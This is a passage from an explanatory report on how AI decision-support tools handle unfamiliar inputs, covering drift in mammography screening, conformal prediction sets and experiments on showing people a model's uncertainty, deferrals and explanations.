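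The team then ran the program at 12 London sites without showing its results to the people reading the scans. The run started in late 2023, but the team had set the program's thresholds using data from about 2016. After about two weeks, the program was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had aimed for a gap of no more than two percentage points, so it raised the thresholds. The gap narrowed to 2.0 points at the first service but was still 5.3 points at the second.

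The program still ranked the scans well. In both the old and the new data, a scan with cancer had about a 98% chance of scoring higher than a healthy one. A new threshold could help because the scores had risen but their order had largely stayed the same. If a new scanner changes the order, for instance by hiding the fine specks of calcium that can indicate cancer, no threshold will fix the problem and the developer has to retrain the model. Kelly and colleagues likewise distinguish moderate drift from larger changes in how machines take the images.

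### Noticing the change

Scores rose in both British studies, and a rise is easier to notice than a fall. A service that screens 500 women a week with a program that normally flags 6.5% of them would see about 32 flagged. If a software upgrade doubled that to 65, the staff would notice within a week, because the weekly count normally varies by only about five or six either way.

If a scanner lowered the scores of cancers, the service would find it much harder to notice. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, the service finds about four a week, too few to tell whether the program is missing more than it used to. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, which the service would need roughly nine months to a year to collect. Cancers that both the program and the readers missed might take years to appear.

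That is why the London team monitored the recall rate, which is available immediately. The recall rate is only a stand-in for accuracy, and it also depends on which women attend. At the London services, both the program's results and the readers' results varied considerably from week to week.

Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of scans representative of its patients. In an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, she warns that experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook changes after an update. A stored set of scans is a good test of a new version of the AI because the hospital already knows which of the women had cancer, but it can't be used to check the effect of a new scanner, since all the stored scans came from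 the old one.

A programme could track the scores separately for each scanner and each version of its software. Image files normally record both. When a scanner changes, the programme could also go back to two readers for every scan from it until staff have checked the scores and reset the threshold. This is also deferral, but because it depends on a known event, it would work even when the model is confidently wrong. If one scanner in five changes and the Swedish rule applies to the others, the programme needs about 128 readings per 100 women for a few weeks instead of 110.

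## Experiments on showing people the model's doubt

Software can show an answer with a sign of doubt, such as a percentage, a list of other possible answers or a written explanation, instead of withholding it. Designers hope people will check the doubtful answers more carefully. Researchers have tested several of these displays, mostly with volunteers and only sometimes with unfamiliar inputs. Some displays made people more accurate, while others only made them more confident.

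### How to build a prediction set

A score of 60% shows that the model may be wrong, but not what the right answer might be. A prediction set lists the possible answers. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail. The method produces sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

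For example, a clinic that wants its lists to contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time needs 99 photographs that have known diagnoses and that the developers did not use in training.

1. The clinic runs the model on each photograph and notes the probability it gives to the correct diagnosis. The photograph's score is 1 minus that probability, so a high score means that the model considered the truth unlikely.
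2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new photograph, it calculates the same score for every possible diagnosis and lists each one that scores no higher than the cut-off.

In symbols, the set for a new photograph x is

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q \,\}$$

where p_y(x) is the model's probability for diagnosis y, and q is the cut-off. If q is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A photograph that gets probabilities of 92%, 5% and 3% has one diagnosis on its list, and one that gets 45%, 30%, 20% and 5% has three.

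The 90% comes from ranking the scores. The correct diagnosis for the new photograph also has a score, though it is still unknown. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, that score is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th when all 100 are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. Ties can only raise the chance. This holds even for a poor model, but its lists usually have to be longer to reach the same rate.

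A weakness of this simple score is that the list is empty when the model spreads its probability so thinly over many diagnoses that none reaches 15%. The experiments below used a variant called RAPS, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer downwards and penalises long lists. With RAPS, a thin spread normally produces a long list.

### Why new cases have to resemble the old ones

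The argument about ranks fails when the new photographs differ from the 99. If the 99 were sharp and the new ones are blurred, the correct diagnosis will tend to get a worse score than before. It might meet the cut-off, and so appear on the list, only 50% of the time, while the screen still showed 90%. A model that is confidently wrong can also list only the wrong diagnosis.

Some newer versions of the method give more weight to known cases that resemble the new ones, but the designers have to know how the inputs have changed. Others adjust the cut-off as people find mistakes, which works only if someone soon learns the right answers.

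Even on familiar inputs, the 90% is an average across cases. If five photographs in six are easy, lists that contain the correct answer for 98% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones still reach 90% overall. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers have mistakenly described these lists as measures of uncertainty for individual cases. The rate also depends on which 99 cases the clinic happened to collect. It will typically fall within about three percentage points of 90%, and collecting four times as many cases would halve that spread.

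### One answer, ten answers or a set

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested whether showing people a list of possible labels helps them. They asked 600 people recruited online to each label 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. A quarter of the participants got no help. The others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a prediction set sorted by confidence but without probabilities. Anyone who disagreed with the model could search the full list of categories.

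Four of each person's photographs were ordinary, like those the model was trained on. The researchers corrupted the other 12 with blur, snow or frost, as severely as their software allowed. They called a photograph easy or hard according to how much probability the model gave to the right label, and included equal numbers of each. The table shows people's estimated accuracy with each display for four groups of photographs.

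| Photographs | Model's top answer correct | Average length of set | One answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 40% | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 100% | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 0% | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 10% | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On hard corrupted photographs, people did best with prediction sets, even though the sets were very long. Compared with no help, the sets nearly doubled accuracy where they averaged 30 labels but made no difference where they averaged 91. People with no help got 23.6% right in the first group of photographs and 52.2% in the second. People shown a single answer, which was nearly always wrong, did worse than people with no help in both groups. For photographs like those in the last row, Zhang and colleagues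 suggest that it may be better to show no prediction at all.

Prediction sets lowered accuracy on the easy corrupted photographs, where the model's top answer was always right. People who saw only that answer were about ten percentage points more accurate than people who had to pick it out of a list. Long sets also lowered accuracy on hard ordinary photographs. People given sets averaging about 52 labels were right 52.8% of the time. Some of those photographs were probably harder for people too, but many participants overlooked the right label when it was on the list. When people labelled an ordinary photograph wrongly, the right label was in the prediction set 60% of the time and in the top ten 80% of the time.

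A designer who knew which photographs were hard for the model could show a set of labels for those and a single answer for the rest. The length of the set is only a rough guide to difficulty, since half of the easy corrupted photographs had sets averaging 28 labels.

The experiment did not test what happens when the sets usually leave out the right label. The 90% argument no longer applied to the corrupted photographs, but the sets grew so much that they still contained the right label for nine in ten of the hard ones participants saw. Across other selections of corrupted photographs, the rate was about 80%. Of the people with sets, 48% took all their answers for corrupted photographs from the list, compared with 25% of those with a top ten. If the right label had usually been missing, people who stuck to the list would have been wrong most of the time.

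The corruption also made the photographs hard for people to see, so the results may not apply to a sharp picture from a new scanner, which a specialist can still read accurately when the model no longer can.

Participants did not seem to notice that sets helped them most. Each correct label earned 25 cents, and compared with no help, sets earned each person an extra $0.98, the top ten $0.88 and a single answer $0.86. Yet people said they would pay about the same to use each display again ($1.78 for sets, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.70 for a single answer). A hospital that let its staff choose a display by preference might not get the one that helped them most.

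### Short sets on familiar inputs

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports more favourable results. The main experiment had 450 participants and three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the two lists to contain the right answer about equally often, and told people how often. Neither list showed probabilities.

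In all three tasks, people shown prediction sets were more accurate than people shown the model's top three answers. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and they helped most when they contained only one. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with the top three. A less efficient version of the method raised the average set size from 2.49 answers to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

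This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that short sets worked better than long ones on ordinary photographs. Their top-ten list also showed probabilities, which may explain why it beat the sets on easy photographs. Cresswell's top three gave people no way to tell a confident answer from a doubtful one.

Cresswell and colleagues drew the test items from the same source as the cases they used to set the cut-off, so their experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. However, the model was poor at recognising some objects, including bandages, batteries and buckets, and people shown its prediction sets tended to do worse on these than people without help. In two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people using the sets.

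### Telling people that the model has deferred

When a model defers a case to a person, its designers have to decide what to tell that person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat set these cameras off, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. Their model separated empty pictures from the rest and deferred the 1% on which its confidence was lowest. The researchers estimated that this would cut the human work from about 300 hours a month to at most three.

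The 198 participants each judged 80 deferred photographs, some with an animal that was hard to find because it was far away or well hidden. They saw no message for a quarter of the photographs. For the rest, they saw that the model had deferred, what it had guessed, or both. The figures for the two displays with a guess are calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
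|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | About 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | About 59% |

Mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by about three points, and showing the guess lowered it by about two. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew a picture was difficult. In the experiment, people saw the message on half of the pictures. If the researchers are right, the effect may fade in a job where every picture is a deferred one, because the message would no longer single any out.

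The guess was right on half of the photographs. When people saw it without a mention of deferral, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points where the guess was right and fell by 8.7 points where it was wrong. The loss was larger because people and the model tended to make the same mistakes. Without any message, people already agreed with the model on 69.6% of the photographs it got right but on only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so wrong guesses could mislead more people than correct guesses could help.

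The researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right exactly half the time. Across everything it deferred, it would have been right 57.7% of the time. At that rate, the same gains and losses would leave people less than one point worse off. The case for hiding the guess is weaker in practice than in the experiment, but there is still no sign that showing it would help.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

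Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the model's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this. In one, people made a decision alone, then saw the program's suggestion and could change their minds. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. The program was simulated and overlooked that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In all the versions with help, it explained each suggestion with estimates of how much carbohydrate it would cut and how similar it would taste. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

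| | All meals | Meals where the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three designs that made people think first | 57% | 27% |

When the program was wrong, the three designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people using them still did far worse than people who saw no suggestions. The 27% figure combines the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a forced wait.

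The designs made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals. If they improved it when the program was wrong, they must have reduced it when the program was right, and the averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on those meals. That trade-off would be worthwhile for a school deciding whether to send armed police to a student, but perhaps not for someone choosing a meal.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the designs that made them think as more complex than the plain version (2.95 against 2.64). They also rated these designs slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), though chance could explain those two differences. Across the study, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Low user ratings are therefore a poor reason to drop such a design, though they are a practical problem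 if staff are meant to keep using it.

The benefit was also greater for people who said they enjoy demanding mental work, particularly on the complete task, which included choosing a replacement.

### Percentages and explanations as warnings

Buçinca and colleagues also showed one group the program's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure, in addition to the explanation. This group did not do significantly better than people who saw the explanation alone. In face-matching experiments, similarity scores helped in some displays but not in others.

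Showing people a percentage for a model's uncertainty may make them less sure of themselves without making them more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a percentage for the chatbot's uncertainty about the whole answer, another saw a percentage for each step of its reasoning, a third saw shading on individual words, and a control group saw none of these. Both kinds of percentage lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not change how often they agreed with the chatbot. Shaded words made people agree with it more. No display reliably improved accuracy. People who saw a percentage for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided, perhaps because they treated the percentages as a substitute for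 checking.

Inaccurate confidence estimates may be part of the reason. The researchers deliberately did not adjust the chatbot's estimates, and current methods often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

Written explanations could help people by exposing bad reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that whether explanations help depends on the task. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles. They got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they were then shown a written explanation or a map of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

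The team then gave 100 people harder visual puzzles and 80 people logic questions from the US law school entrance test. Both groups worked with an AI that was right 60% of the time. The next table shows how often people rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| A written explanation by a language model | 16.2% | 47.5% |
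| Its probability for each option | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Explanations worked best on the logic questions, where they raised overall accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 47.0% for probabilities and 48.5% for the answer alone. Readers could probably check each step against the question. On the visual puzzles, probabilities seemed to warn readers better than explanations did, but chance could explain the difference. The explanations and probabilities for those puzzles also came from different models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

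*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people. Some read an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, some read an explanation of its verdict, and the rest read neither. Explaining the uncertainty had no measurable effect on people's confidence in their decisions (5.70 to 5.78 out of 7 across the three groups) or on how much they said they relied on the AI. People in all three groups were slightly less confident when the AI's certainty was low, so they did notice the doubt.

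None of these explanation studies used inputs unlike the model's training data. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did, but it used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges instead of people. The judges saw forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use and the data behind them, and had to say whether each forecast was reliable. For some forecasts, the researchers had replaced the recent readings with implausible ones, unusually low in winter and high in summer.

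The judges recognised 30% of the forecasts based on altered readings as unreliable when they had no written explanation, but only 15% when they had one. The explanations accurately described how the forecasting model had used the false readings, which apparently made the forecasts seem sensible. On unaltered data, the judges correctly called at least 95% of the forecasts reliable with or without an explanation, so a developer who tested the explanations only on such data would have seen no harm.

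In another of the team's tests, the judges became about as confident after reading an explanation written for a different forecast as after reading the right one. This suggests that the content of an explanation matters less than its presence. Lukassen and colleagues think the effects could be larger in people, but they have not tested this. They propose a separate warning for unusual inputs, placed before the explanation so that fluent text cannot obscure it. That is a sensible precaution, though its reliability would depend on how well the system detects unusual inputs.

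### Volunteers, small bonuses and short sessions

Almost all the people in these experiments were volunteers with little at stake. Zhang's participants worked for about 20 minutes and could earn at most $8. Buçinca's worked for about 15 minutes, and the best performer in each batch received an extra $3. Nobody in either study had to stay attentive through a working day or take responsibility for an arrest. A message that makes people concentrate in their first half-hour may be one they ignore after a month, as they do other frequent alerts. With longer use, people may also learn when to distrust a system, which a short session gives them little chance to do.

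Most of the experiments also counted every mistake equally. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees a skin condition that is probably psoriasis but could be melanoma, which is much worse to miss. A prediction set that lists both could prompt the doctor to test for melanoma, even if it didn't make the doctor any better at naming the disease. A score based on correct labels would not measure that benefit.

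The wider research has the same limits. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Twenty of them used novices. The tested designs helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

Researchers have confirmed that wrong answers from a model mislead professionals, most clearly in experiments with radiologists reading mammograms. There is much less evidence on whether the remedies help them. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs took Bondi and colleagues' test. Both did better when they knew the model had deferred, but two people are too few to settle the question. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which checklists and deliberate pauses improved doctors' diagnoses, though without an AI system. Neither Zhang's team nor Cresswell's tested prediction sets on specialists. A radiologist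 might rule out most of a long list at a glance, or might have no time to read it.
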